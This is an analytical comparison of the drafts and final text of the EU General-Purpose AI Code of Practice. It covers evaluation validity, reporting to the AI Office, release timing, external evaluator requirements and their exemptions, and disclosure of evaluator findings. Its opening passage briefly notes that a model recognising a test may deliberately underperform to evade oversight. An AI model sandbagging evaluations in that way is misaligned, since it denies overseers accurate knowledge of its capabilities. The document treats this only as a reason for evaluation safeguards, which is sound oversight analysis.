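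Appendix 3.1 of the final text names the three remaining criteria, and the glossary defines them. The list of evidence for internal validity grew to include precautions against bias when people mark the answers, such as hiding from them which version of a model produced an answer. It also gained techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, since a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. The list for external validity became shorter and no longer mentions either experts or questions that were kept out of development, although Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have expertise in the risk concerned.

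The second draft relied on the judgement of most AI safety researchers to determine what counted as "state of the art". The term now means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice is what providers of these models accept as best practice. The new definition does not specify who decides where the forefront lies.

The verdicts below compare the final text with the second draft.

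| Element | Duty in the final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external validity | Applies to every evaluation in a full risk assessment | Strengthened, but harder to check |
| State-of-the-art methods | Apply to every such evaluation | Strengthened, but harder to check |
| Reproduction | Evaluations must be reproducible, but nobody has to reproduce them | Softened |
| Portability | None | Cut |
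| Peer-review standard | None; peer review is one possible sign of reproducibility | Cut |
| Elicitation effort | Techniques must at least match those of likely misusers; no measure of hours | Softened |
| Model-independent evidence | Required for each systemic risk, with no minimum number of kinds | Softened |
| Exploratory research | Open-ended testing, with no minimum share of research hours | Softened |
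| Sharing of tools and guidance | None; mentioned in a recital | Cut |
| Evaluations that allow forecasting | None; the Framework must estimate when models will reach higher risk tiers | Cut |
| Monitoring after release | Must be appropriate, with no minimum number of methods | Softened |

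## Whether the regulator saw the company's own report, and when

Before a company releases a model, its executives may read an internal report on what the tests found and why the remaining risk is tolerable. In the first draft, the Chairs wanted the AI Office to receive the same report, and to do so before the company decided whether to release the model, but they dropped both demands five weeks later.

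### The identical-report rule

Sub-Measure 13.8 of the European Commission's first draft required any report shared with the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally for a development or deployment decision". Measure 13 also required the report to form the basis of such decisions.

An accurate report to the AI Office can still give a very different impression from the company's internal report. Suppose a company tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. The internal report records that the model stayed below the company's limit, that two of the five testers thought the elicitation was too weak, and that another month of testing would let a competitor release first. The report written for the AI Office gives the score, describes the elicitation and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office does not learn that the testers disagreed or that the company was in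 a hurry.

A shared report also gives a company a reason to be accurate, because understating a risk to the regulator would also mislead its own executives. But the AI Office could not easily have checked that executives had relied on the report it received. Internal documents can also be hard for outsiders to follow, since they are written for people who already know the company's systems and earlier decisions.

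The Chairs explained the removal in the European Commission's second draft. Some unnamed respondents had called the rule onerous and warned that it would harm internal decision-making. For example, the Chairs wrote, legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

The complaint about the burden is weak for a company that already bases its decisions on a single report, since sending a copy is less work than writing a second version. It is stronger for a company that relies on slides, test dashboards and conversations, because that company would have had to write a formal report for its development decisions as well as its releases, with enough scientific detail for independent assessment.

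The warning about lawyers is more serious. Because a regulator may later use a report as evidence against the company, lawyers have a reason to check it first and perhaps to discourage tests that could produce awkward results. Staff might then raise their doubts only in conversation. The AI Office would still receive the real internal report, but the report would be less candid, and the company's executives would be less well informed too.

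However, the Chairs cited no case in which this had happened. The rule covered the report, not every research note behind it. Any duty to report unwelcome results also gives lawyers a similar motive, and the Chairs later accepted that risk when they required companies to report all relevant evaluation results. They could have tried a narrower rule that let the company write its own report for the AI Office but required it to include every material finding and objection its executives had seen.

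The second draft proposed a KPI under which the board members or other supervisors who oversee systemic risk would have had access to at least everything the company documented for the AI Office. This would have stopped a company from telling the AI Office more than it told its own board, but the company could still have told the AI Office less. The third draft dropped this KPI along with all the others.

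### Reasons for release

In place of the identical report, Measure 5.3 of the second draft required the reasoning and information used to justify a deployment decision. The company had to set out "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence in the report to the safety and security claims it relied on. It also had to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. In the cyber example, the chain might run as follows:

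1. The company's Framework treats the risk as unacceptable once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.
2. The model failed in all 30 attempts on such networks, even with additional tools and better prompts.
3. The company concludes that the model is below that level and that it can release it.
4. The conclusion would no longer hold if the company gave the model more powerful tools or if further training improved its hacking skills.

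The AI Office can question each step of the argument. It might point out that 30 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 percent, or that the test networks were easier to defend than real ones. The argument might be less clear in an internal report. But the company may have made its decision for a different reason, and it could still leave out the two testers who disagreed.

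The Chairs narrowed this duty in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Measure II.8.2, the reasoning had to show that the systemic risk was acceptable, with a sufficient safety margin. The Chairs said they had focused the duty on whether mitigations were adequate because of feedback about the many factors that can influence a deployment decision. A company that had also considered its competitors' release dates would not have had to mention them.

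Measure 7.2 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues requires the company to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and to describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. This gives the AI Office part of what it would have learned from the internal report. But the company does not have to attach the documents its executives read, and the measure does not mention internal disagreement.

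Measure 10.1 also requires companies to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and to show the AI Office this information on request. They don't have to compile it until the AI Office asks, so this account too may be written for the regulator. The AI Office can also request existing documents, but only if it has some reason to think they differ from the official report.

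The failure conditions became more useful in the final text, where Measure 7.6 lists the occurrence of one as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. If the company in the example wanted to give its model more powerful tools, it would have to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model on the market.

Employees are another possible source of information about what executives knew. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and by not retaliating against people who give authorities information about those risks. The Chairs considered existing legal protections for whistleblowers too limited. In their closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting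 channel that allows anonymous communication.

### The cost-benefit analysis

Sub-Measure 14.2 of the first draft let a company go ahead in some cases where its Framework would otherwise have required it to stop, if it improved its mitigations or presented a cost-benefit analysis. Sub-Measure 13.5 required the company to include any such analysis in the report. The AI Office would therefore have seen when a company accepted a higher risk for the sake of a model's benefits, and how it had weighed the two.

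In the second draft, the Chairs removed both the disclosure and the exception without commenting on either. A company that had decided not to proceed now needed appropriate mitigations and any further assessment necessary to show that the risk was below the unacceptable level. The draft still encouraged companies to consider benefits when giving their reasons for deployment. In the final text, Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

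The AI Office therefore lost less than the deletion of Sub-Measure 13.5 suggests, because companies may no longer make the decisions that this clause would have revealed. Benefits can still influence a decision indirectly, since companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify these criteria in the Framework, which the AI Office receives, but they do not have to provide an analysis of the benefits.

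### The delivery date

Sub-Measure 20.3 of the first draft required companies to send reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market. It set no minimum interval, so a company could have sent its report on the morning of the decision.

Providers were concerned that sending a report before releasing a model might suggest that they needed approval to release it. In response, the Chairs made the report due by the time the model was placed on the market. Measure 19.4 of the second draft encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier but did not require this. The Chairs described the new date as a clarification, although it changed the duty.

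Providers had some reason to suspect that the AI Office was meant to read the report and then permit the release. Sub-Measure 14.3 required the Framework to state when, rather than whether, decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", and it named the AI Office as an example. The AI Office's possible role as an external tester raised the same suspicion. But Sub-Measure 20.3 did not require a company to wait for a reply, and Article 55 of the Act does not make release subject to approval.

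The Chairs also clarified the ambiguity in Measure 13.4 of the second draft, which stated that companies did not need outside involvement or authorisation and only had to be open about whether they had it. A similar sentence in Measure 19.4 would have addressed the fear of formal approval without changing the date.

Informal pressure is harder to rule out. If officials raise concerns before a release, the company may still go ahead, but it knows the warning could count against it in a later investigation. Some companies would probably postpone the release. Early delivery of the report would therefore have given the AI Office influence that the Act does not expressly provide.

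That influence would have been most valuable for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot take back downloaded copies. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it when the AI Office finds a problem.

The AI Office might also have had too few staff to read a long report before the release, even if it arrived two weeks early. In their closing statement, the Chairs described the Office's staff as exceptional but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

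In the third draft, the Chairs dropped the encouragement to deliver the report two weeks early and said this part of the commitment had no major changes. Measure II.14.4 required an unredacted report by the time the company first made the model available, and updated versions within five business days of their confirmation.

The final text keeps these deadlines but allows a company to deliver the report, or an update, up to 15 business days late. Measure 7.7 allows this only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the evaluation results, the samples of inputs and outputs, the description of safeguards or the reports by outside evaluators.

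For up to three weeks after a release, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it. The extra time is only for delivering the report, because the company must still complete its full risk assessment before the release.

The table shows the deadlines for a company that decides on 11 September 2026 to release a model on 21 September.

| Version | When the AI Office would receive the full report |
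|---|---|
| First draft | Before the decision on 11 September |
| Second draft | By 21 September, with delivery by 7 September encouraged |
| Third draft | By 21 September |
| Final text | By 21 September, or by 12 October if the company qualifies for the delay |

### Reports during training

Sub-Measure 11.2 of the first draft also required companies to collect evidence at regular milestones during training and update an in-progress report to an extent that matched the risks. The draft suggested a milestone at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computation that accounts for more efficient training methods. A model whose effective compute grew from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations would have passed three such milestones.

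The draft did not explicitly require companies to send each of these versions to the AI Office. But reports were due before the decisions they concerned, including decisions about development. So if a company used the in-progress report to decide whether to continue training, it should have sent the report to the AI Office before making that decision.

In the second draft, the Chairs kept the milestones but removed the running report. They wrote that they had avoided requiring unnecessary documentation. Companies still had to document their evidence in a Model Report before deploying a model, even if only internally, but they did not have to send the report until they placed the model on the market. The Chairs also limited the duty to models placed on the EU market, whereas the first draft had covered any model with systemic risk that a signatory developed.

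The third draft brought back some reporting during development in another form. Companies must notify the AI Office when a model meets or will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Measure II.9.2 would have required them to send an assessment, within four weeks of that notification, of whether their Framework was adequate for the new model. The assessment would have had to include forecasts of the model's capabilities, the risk analysis results available by then and the planned mitigations.

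Companies would have had to update this assessment at later milestones if significant risks arose during development and the information had materially changed. One example of such a risk was using AI to make the company's researchers five times as productive. Companies would not have had to update the assessment if they had completed one in the previous 12 weeks or had already released the model. For models that posed such risks during development, the AI Office would have had a clearer right to information during training than under the first draft.

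The Chairs said in March that they expected to streamline these assessments further, and the final text no longer requires a separate one for each model. Measure 1.2 requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable points during development, and companies do not have to send the results to the AI Office before release. Under Measures 1.1 and 1.4, the AI Office should receive the Framework no later than about a week before a release, but the Framework does not show how the new model performed in tests.

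### Verdict on each duty

| Element | First appeared in | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same report as used internally | First draft | Cut | The company may write a separate report for the AI Office |
| Delivery before the decision | First draft | Softened | Due by market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Running report during training | First draft | Cut | Evaluations continue, but the AI Office receives no report on them before release |
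| Any cost-benefit analysis used | First draft | Cut | The Chairs also removed the exception that it could justify |
| Reasons for release | Second draft | Kept | Limited to whether the risk is acceptable, but with an account of how the company decided |
| Conditions under which the reasons fail | Second draft | Strengthened | Their occurrence is now listed as grounds for updating the report |
| Delivery two weeks early | Second draft | Cut | Only ever encouraged, and absent since the third draft |
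| Assessment of each planned model | Third draft | Cut | The AI Office receives only the general Framework before release |

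## When external evaluators had to test a model before release

All four versions of the Code called for external testing before a model's release, but the Chairs changed which models and risks needed it, who could do it, and what a company could do if it found no evaluator. From the second draft onwards, a company no longer had to send the AI Office its Model Report before release, so any outside check before release would have to come from an external evaluator. External evaluators run their own tests, whereas an official reading a Model Report mostly learns about the company's tests.

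### No stated exceptions in the first draft

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the European Commission's first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It named the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators as possible testers. The tests were meant to make the assessment of risks and safeguards more accurate and to give outsiders some assurance. The clause had no exemption for models similar to existing ones and no alternative for a company that could not find a tester.

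However, the general commitment above it, Measure 17, called for independent assessment only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". A company with a low-tier model could have argued that this qualifier also limited the duty to test before deployment. It could also have disputed how much testing was "sufficient".

In open questions printed beside the clauses, the Chairs asked when independent assessment before deployment was appropriate and when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They also asked what made an evaluator suitable and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". The lack of exceptions therefore looks more like unfinished drafting than a decision that outsiders must test every model.

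### The decision rule in the second draft

Measure 16.1 of the European Commission's second draft answered most of those questions. A company had to apply the rule separately to each systemic risk it had identified:

1. The company checks whether it has sufficient evidence that its model adds no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market. If it does not, for example because the model has a new capability or different safeguards, it needs an external assessor for that risk.
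2. If it has the evidence, it checks whether it also has the expertise and information to assess the risk itself. It may not, for instance, if the assessment requires sensitive national security information. In that case it needs an external assessor too.
3. If it passes both checks, it can assess the risk internally.
4. If it needs an assessor, it must search early and notify any qualified assessor in good time. The assessor then carries out the relevant parts of the risk assessment before market placement.
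5. If a good-faith search fails, the company may rely on its internal assessment, but it must justify the lack of an external one in its Model Report.

The first step required a company to use an external evaluator unless it could show that the model added no risk. It could do this by showing that the model was similar to one already on the market. The draft counted models as similar only if they matched so closely in training, capabilities, safeguards, deployment and other respects that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have a very similar risk profile. A company that was unsure could ask the AI Office.

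An assessor could be the AI Office, another government body or a private organisation. Unless the AI Office had already recognised them, assessors had to meet four criteria:

- significant expertise in the risk concerned;
- skill and experience in conducting model evaluations, if relevant to the task;
- information security good enough for the access they would receive;
- sufficient independence from the company, with safeguards such as contract terms that protect their impartiality and policies on conflicts of interest.

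Assessors did not have to be based in the EU. The Chairs also wanted to allow for mutual recognition, so that a test by a foreign government institute, for example, could count under the Code.

### The providers' objections

The Chairs explained in the second draft that they were responding both to respondents who wanted stricter rules on external assessment than those in the first draft and to others who wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular objected to a strict mandate when there were few established evaluators. They also feared that it could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime" and that external assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. Other stakeholders still insisted on mandatory testing before deployment.

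Providers had the same fear about delivering the Model Report early, and the first draft's rule on external testing gave them another reason for it. If a company must have an outside test and has no fallback, an evaluator who declines or has no time can delay the release, even without the power to forbid it. This would have been especially sensitive if the evaluator was the AI Office. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the AI Office and third parties were to carry out the external tests.

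The Chairs responded to this objection in several ways. Companies had a fallback if they searched for an evaluator and failed to find one, so a lack of evaluators could not block a release. Companies had to consider an assessor's findings but were free to disagree with them. The AI Office would see the results only in the Model Report, which was no longer due before release. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added that companies could choose any qualified assessor, and that the Chairs had never meant that the AI Office would necessarily take part in assessments before release.

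The complaint that external tests might be unnecessary is reasonable for a model that closely resembles an existing one, since repeating last year's tests on a slightly cheaper version would probably reveal little. But the exemption in the second draft was broader, because a company could compare its model with any systemic-risk model on the EU market, including a competitor's. The first company to release a model with a dangerous capability would have needed an external assessor, but a second company could have argued that its model, with the same capability, added nothing new, even if no outsider had ever tested its safeguards. The second company would have needed evidence that its safeguards were as good, but the draft did not say how it could know enough about a competitor's model to show this.

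### The argument over Recital 114

Providers also had a legal argument, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate their models but does not mention external evaluators. Recital 114 does refer to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate", and the two sides disagreed about who decides what is appropriate.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, reads the recital as letting the provider choose whether to use external testing, so that a code requiring it would go beyond the Act. The paper proposes that the Code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only when the model poses additional risk, the provider lacks the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors are available. In the Code's second draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise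 was enough to trigger the duty.

The Chairs read Recital 114 differently. They wrote that Measure 16.1 clarified when external assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary, and that this matched their reading of the recital. If what is appropriate depends on the circumstances, a code of practice can reasonably describe those circumstances.

The providers' side is right that the Act alone does not oblige anyone to hire an external evaluator, because a recital cannot add a duty that the articles lack. But "as appropriate" would mean little if a company could always choose internal testing, even when the risk was new and its own team was weak. Article 56 also sets only a minimum for what a code must cover, which suggests that a code may be more detailed than the Act. And a company that rejects external testing can decline to sign the Code.

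The recital is therefore a good argument against requiring external tests of every model, but a weak one against requiring them for new risks.

### External assessment as the default in the third draft

In March 2025, the Chairs extended the duty. Measure II.11.1 of the third draft required companies to use independent external assessors for all the systemic risks they had identified, unless the whole model qualified for an exemption. A company's own expertise no longer affected this requirement. The draft's summary of the commitments loosely described the exception as covering "sufficiently safe" models, but the measure itself contained two narrower exemptions.

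The first covered "safely derived models", which a company makes directly from a model that has already passed the Code's risk assessment, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the original or a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware. To qualify, the derived model had to score no higher than the original on tests of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not have weakened its safeguards.

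The second exemption covered models that were at least as safe as another model on the market. To qualify, a company had to foresee no new way for its model to cause systemic harm. Its model also had to score no higher than the other model on the relevant tests and have no additional capabilities, types of input or output, or access to tools. The other model had to have been through the Code's process or on the market before 2 May 2025, and have no known serious flaws. The company also had to know enough about the other model's design and safeguards. The draft assumed this knowledge only for the company's own models and fully open-source ones, so a company could rarely claim the exemption by comparing its model to a competitor's closed model.

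The Chairs wrote in a note on derived models that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The new conditions closed much of that loophole, because a new flagship model normally outscores its predecessor on at least some tests, so few would have qualified for either exemption.

The search duties also became more specific. Companies had to make their best efforts to find assessors, for example by searching early, notifying suitable candidates and publishing a call for at least two weeks. If they still found nobody, they had to account for the additional risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was acceptable, whereas previously they could rely on their internal assessment.

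Two other changes favoured companies. The duty would have started on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's obligations for providers began. The Chairs described this as a grace period in response to continuing concerns about the lack of evaluators. Companies could also refuse any assessor who would not agree to protect commercially confidential information, even if this left them with no assessor.

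The criteria for assessors still covered expertise and information security. Measure II.4.11 added that each team, internal or external, needed several members with a relevant doctorate or equivalent record, experience of designing a recognised evaluation, or three years' work in a relevant field. Teams also needed enough time, and the draft gave 20 business days as potentially enough for most risks and methods.

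The new rule drew criticism. Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies had singled out "burdensome" external risk assessments as a concern. Küsters's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, found the role of external evaluations still unclear.

### Exemptions for individual risks in the final text

The final text by Samwald and colleagues no longer gives external evaluation a commitment of its own. The rule is in Appendix 3.5, which requires independent external evaluators to conduct model evaluations in addition to the company's own. There are two exemptions:

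- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk.
- The company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search.

The first exemption now applies to individual risks instead of the whole model. If a new model is better than its predecessor at chemistry but no better at hacking, the company may need an external test for chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. This will result in fewer tests than under the third draft, in which one new capability would have required external assessment of every identified risk.

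The conditions for similarity are slightly looser. A company may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and it needs to compare the two models only on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks. However, it must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

A reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received a report on it. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. External evaluators need not have tested such a model. This matters less over time, because a model that matches one from mid-2025 is unlikely to be among the most dangerous models of late 2026.

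A more lasting problem is that small increases in capability can add up. It is unclear whether a model that a company exempted from external testing can become the reference for the next one. The requirement to complete the full assessment suggests that it cannot, but a company might argue that it completed every part that applied. If the AI Office accepted this, the company could release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, without an external test of any of them. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, however, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

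If the search fails, the company must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, as in the third draft. The clause no longer has a grace period or a start date, so for signatories it applied along with the Act's obligations from 2 August 2025, three months earlier than the third draft had planned.

Evaluators must still have expertise in the risk and in conducting evaluations, maintain appropriate information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The glossary now includes independence in its definition of an external evaluator, which must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition leaves unclear whether a fee for the test creates financial dependence. A fee presumably doesn't, since otherwise companies could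 hardly hire anyone, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would be a harder case.

The AI Office no longer appears in the clause as a possible tester or as a body that recognises evaluators, only as a body that smaller companies may ask for help. The detailed requirements for team members have become "indicative qualifications", which allow equivalent experience where a field is new.

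The final text also narrowed the role of external evaluators. The second and third drafts called for external risk assessment, which included model evaluations, but Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires only the evaluations. For example, an external team might find that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but the company can decide alone what that result implies for the risk of a major attack.

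### A model with a new biology capability

Suppose a company wants to release a model on 30 November 2026. The model can work out why a laboratory procedure for growing a virus has failed, which no model on the EU market can do. In other areas, such as cyberattacks, it is no more capable than the company's previous model, which completed the Code's full assessment. The company has a strong internal team of virologists and evaluation specialists. On 5 October, it opens a public call for external evaluators for 20 business days, which would leave another 20 for the tests. But the only two qualified evaluators for biological risks are busy until January.

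Under the first draft, the company would probably have had to wait until January or persuade the AI Office to test the model. It could have argued that external testing was not "appropriate" because its own team was strong, but Measure 17 emphasised high severity tiers, and help with growing viruses is likely to fall into one.

Under the second draft, the company could have released the model on time. The new capability would have triggered the duty to use an external assessor, even though the company had a strong internal team. But because its search for one had failed, the company could have relied on that team and explained the situation in its Model Report. It would not have needed an external assessor for cyberattacks, because it had the expertise to assess that risk and could show that the model did not add to it.

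Under the third draft, the whole model would have lost its exemption because of the biology capability, and the company would also have had to look for external assessors for cyberattacks and every other identified risk. It could still have released the model without an external biology assessment, but only if it judged the risk acceptable after accounting for the missing evidence.

The final text requires the same allowance for biology, while the company can be excused from external tests of the other risks because of its previous model. Suppose the company's limit is that no more than 20 percent of untrained people should be able to complete a certain laboratory task with the model's help. Its own study gives 17 percent, and it adds a safety margin of two percentage points for weak elicitation, which brings the total to an acceptable 19. If it adds another two points because no outsider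 has checked the study, the total becomes 21, and it must improve its safeguards or postpone the release. If it adds only half a point, it can go ahead. The Code sets no minimum for this allowance, so its effect depends on how honestly the company estimates what an external evaluator might have found.

The AI Office could also question whether the search failed. Both evaluators could have tested the model in January, but the company had chosen an earlier release date. Appendix 3.5 does not explicitly require a company to postpone a release until an evaluator is free, but it does require an early search. Companies usually know about a new model months in advance and can book evaluators before it is finished. A call that opens eight weeks before release leaves just enough time for the search and the tests, and none to negotiate a contract. The company's case would be much stronger if it had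 started searching in the spring.

### How far a shortage of evaluators justifies exemptions

Few people disputed that the market for evaluators was immature when the Chairs were writing the Code. The Chairs themselves had called it immature in November 2024, and supporters of mandatory testing agreed. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement for the think tank Interface, described the field as nascent but drew the opposite conclusion to the providers.

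The lobby-register paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that mandatory external tests would use up limited resources without clear benefit. It said that there were few expert assessors of systemic risks, that the science and standards of evaluation were still young, and that there was no established way to tell whether an external test was valid. The paper also objected to fixed qualifications such as a doctorate, arguing that nobody had shown they predicted good evaluations and that they might exclude useful people.

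Of these claims, the shortage of experts is the best reason for an exemption, because a company may be unable to find an external evaluator. But it justifies exempting only companies that have searched and failed. The claim that the science is young is a weaker reason, because internal teams use the same unproven methods. If anything, uncertain methods make a second opinion more useful. Soder and Oueslati argued that evaluators have great discretion over how they test a model, which gives a company with a financial interest more opportunities to bias the outcome.

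They also argued that a mandate would help create the missing market, since new evaluation organisations have little reason to train staff and build secure facilities if companies can decline their services. They cited the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, because it requires very large online platforms to undergo external scrutiny every year even though platform assessment was also a new field. They considered the cost minimal for developers that spend millions or billions on training a model. Smaller companies that build products on these models lack the bargaining power to demand proof of safety and the means to obtain it themselves. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a related comparison with cars, where regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it.

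A legal duty could plausibly create a market for evaluators, but this would take a few years, and a company with a model to release needs an evaluator within weeks. Public testing bodies could meet part of the need. Soder and Oueslati pointed to government institutes in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and called for public funding and an accreditation scheme run by the AI Office. They proposed mandatory testing by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text gives the same period, 20 business days, but only as an example, and it also exempts similar models.

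Neither position statement gave the number of evaluators or an estimate of how many models they could test in a year. Totals would not show whether there were enough evaluators, because capacity differs between risks. A company might find several teams that can test hacking skills but nobody with both the biological knowledge and the security to handle dangerous results. Evaluators who can test one model in four weeks may also be unavailable if three developers plan releases in the same month.

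Companies control part of the supply, because an expert team cannot assess a model properly without adequate access. Under the final text, evaluators must receive, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and technical data from inside the model. They must also receive relevant information about its training and earlier test results, and enough time, with 20 business days again the benchmark. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. The lobby-register paper recommended less emphasis on deep access and suggested alternatives such as outside contributions to a company's own tests. These are easier to arrange, but they leave more of the design and interpretation to the company.

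The market was immature in 2024 and 2025, which therefore justified a fallback and perhaps a short grace period, but not making external tests optional, since that would also have excused companies that could easily have found an evaluator. In late 2026, a signatory has to show that its own search for an evaluator for a particular risk failed, and cannot rely on a general claim that the market is immature. The results of such searches would be much better evidence of the market's current state than the general statements of early 2025, but companies do not have to publish them.

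### Verdict on each element

| Element | First appeared in | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | First draft | Softened | Still the default, but with exemptions for similar models and failed searches |
| AI Office as a possible tester | First draft | Cut | The final text mentions only its support for smaller companies |
| External assessment where the company lacks expertise | Second draft | Cut | A similar model is exempt even if the internal team is weak |
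| Proof that a model adds no risk | Second draft | Strengthened | The company must know the reference model well, which usually rules out competitors' closed models |
| Outside assessment of the risk as a whole | Second draft | Softened | External evaluators only have to conduct model evaluations |
| Qualification criteria | Second draft | Kept | Independence moved to the glossary, and protection of trade secrets was added |
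| Search for an evaluator | Second draft | Strengthened | Early search still required, now with a call of 20 business days as an example |
| Allowance for a missing external test | Third draft | Kept | Companies must count the uncertainty, but the Code sets no minimum |
| External assessment of every risk when one capability is new | Third draft | Softened | Companies can now claim the exemption risk by risk |

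## What had to be reported from external evaluators, and their access after release

The AI Office learns what an external evaluator found mainly from the company's Model Report, while everyone else relies on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Across the four versions, the Chairs kept most of the reporting requirements for external tests done before release, but dropped the company's duty to state where it disagreed with an evaluator. They replaced the first draft's general aim for testing after release with fairly detailed rules on access and publication.

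### Evaluators' reports before release

Measure 17 of the European Commission's first draft mentioned that independent experts might review the Model Report, but the draft had no clause on reports that evaluators wrote themselves. The European Commission's second draft introduced four duties:

- Measure 5.4 required the Model Report to include any reports from external assessors who had reviewed the model before deployment. This was subject to a responsible disclosure policy, meaning rules on how and when someone may reveal a flaw so that the company has time to fix it.
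- Measure 16.1 required the company to justify its choice of assessor by the Code's qualification criteria, unless the AI Office had recognised the assessor.
- Under the same measure, a company that disagreed with an assessor's conclusions or recommendations had to specify the disagreement in the Model Report.
- If the company had needed an assessor but failed to find one, it had to justify the absence.

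Measure 5.2 also required the company to describe whether and how outside assessments had informed its decision to release the model.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the first duty in Measure II.8.4 but limited it. The company had to include "any available reports", but only to the extent that its existing confidentiality obligations allowed and the assessors kept control over the publication of their findings. The Chairs described this as a clarification, writing that a company could refer to a report instead of reproducing it and should respect existing agreements, for example on publication.

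Measure 7.4 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues has almost the same wording. It adds that a company does not implicitly endorse a report by including it.

The confidentiality condition makes sense for a public document, but less so for one that goes to the AI Office, which Article 78 of the AI Act already requires to protect confidential information. Some evaluators do have secrets of their own, such as classified material that a government institute may have used, or test questions that lose their value if they leak. But the condition also covers a contract that a company has drawn up to keep an unfavourable report private.

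Measure 7.3 narrows this gap because it requires companies to report all relevant evaluation results, with no exemption for those obtained by external evaluators. The AI Office should therefore receive the scores even if it does not receive the evaluator's report, but it could still miss the evaluator's interpretation, criticisms and advice. It would also miss these if the company had asked for a spoken briefing instead of a report, since the Code does not require evaluators to write anything down.

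### The missing statement of disagreement

The third draft does not include the duty to specify disagreements in its clauses on Model Reports or external assessors, and the final text does not include it at all. In their notes on those two commitments, the Chairs do not mention the change, but they say they had gathered reporting duties from across the Code into the commitment on Model Reports. The duty had been in Measure 16.1, outside that commitment, so the Chairs may have omitted it by mistake during the move or decided it was unnecessary.

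Suppose an external evaluator tests a model's hacking skills before release. The model breaks into six of ten test networks, and the evaluator gets past the company's safeguards within two days. In its report, the evaluator recommends offering the model only to vetted customers at first. In the company's own tests, the safeguards block 98 percent of harmful requests, and the company releases the model to everyone.

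Under the second draft, the Model Report would have contained the evaluator's report and a statement that the company had rejected the recommendation. An official could have started with that statement and asked why 98 percent was good enough if a skilled attacker needed only two days.

Under the final text, the company must attach the evaluator's report if it can, and Measure 7.2 requires it to describe "whether and how" the evaluator's input informed its decision. An honest description would mention the advice the company rejected. But the company could write only that it had considered the evaluation along with its own results, and the AI Office would have to compare two long documents to find the conflict. If the evaluator's report is confidential, the AI Office may never learn of the rejected advice.

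The sentence about endorsement also means that an official can infer less from a company's silence. If companies must state their disagreements, a company that states none has in effect accepted the evaluator's conclusions. Under the final text, a company that attaches a critical report without comment has neither accepted nor rejected its conclusions.

In December, the Chairs had reassured providers that they were free to disagree with assessors. Requiring them to report any disagreement was a modest condition for that freedom, and writing a paragraph about it would have taken very little work. Dropping the duty does remove a reason for companies to choose mild evaluators, or to press them for softer wording before they finish the report. The duty would also apply less often now that external evaluators only have to run evaluations, but they still draw conclusions from their tests that a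 company could dispute.

### Choice, absence and working conditions

The other two duties from Measure 16.1 remained. In the third draft, a company still had to justify its choice of assessor unless the AI Office had recognised the assessor in the meantime. The final text drops that exception and requires an explanation for every choice.

A company without an external evaluator must show which exemption it relied on. If it searched for an evaluator and failed to find one, it must explain how the search met the Code's conditions. If it relied on its model's similarity to an earlier one, Measure 7.3 requires it to justify how the model meets each similarity criterion. The AI Office can use these explanations to notice when a company repeatedly reports that it could not find an evaluator in time.

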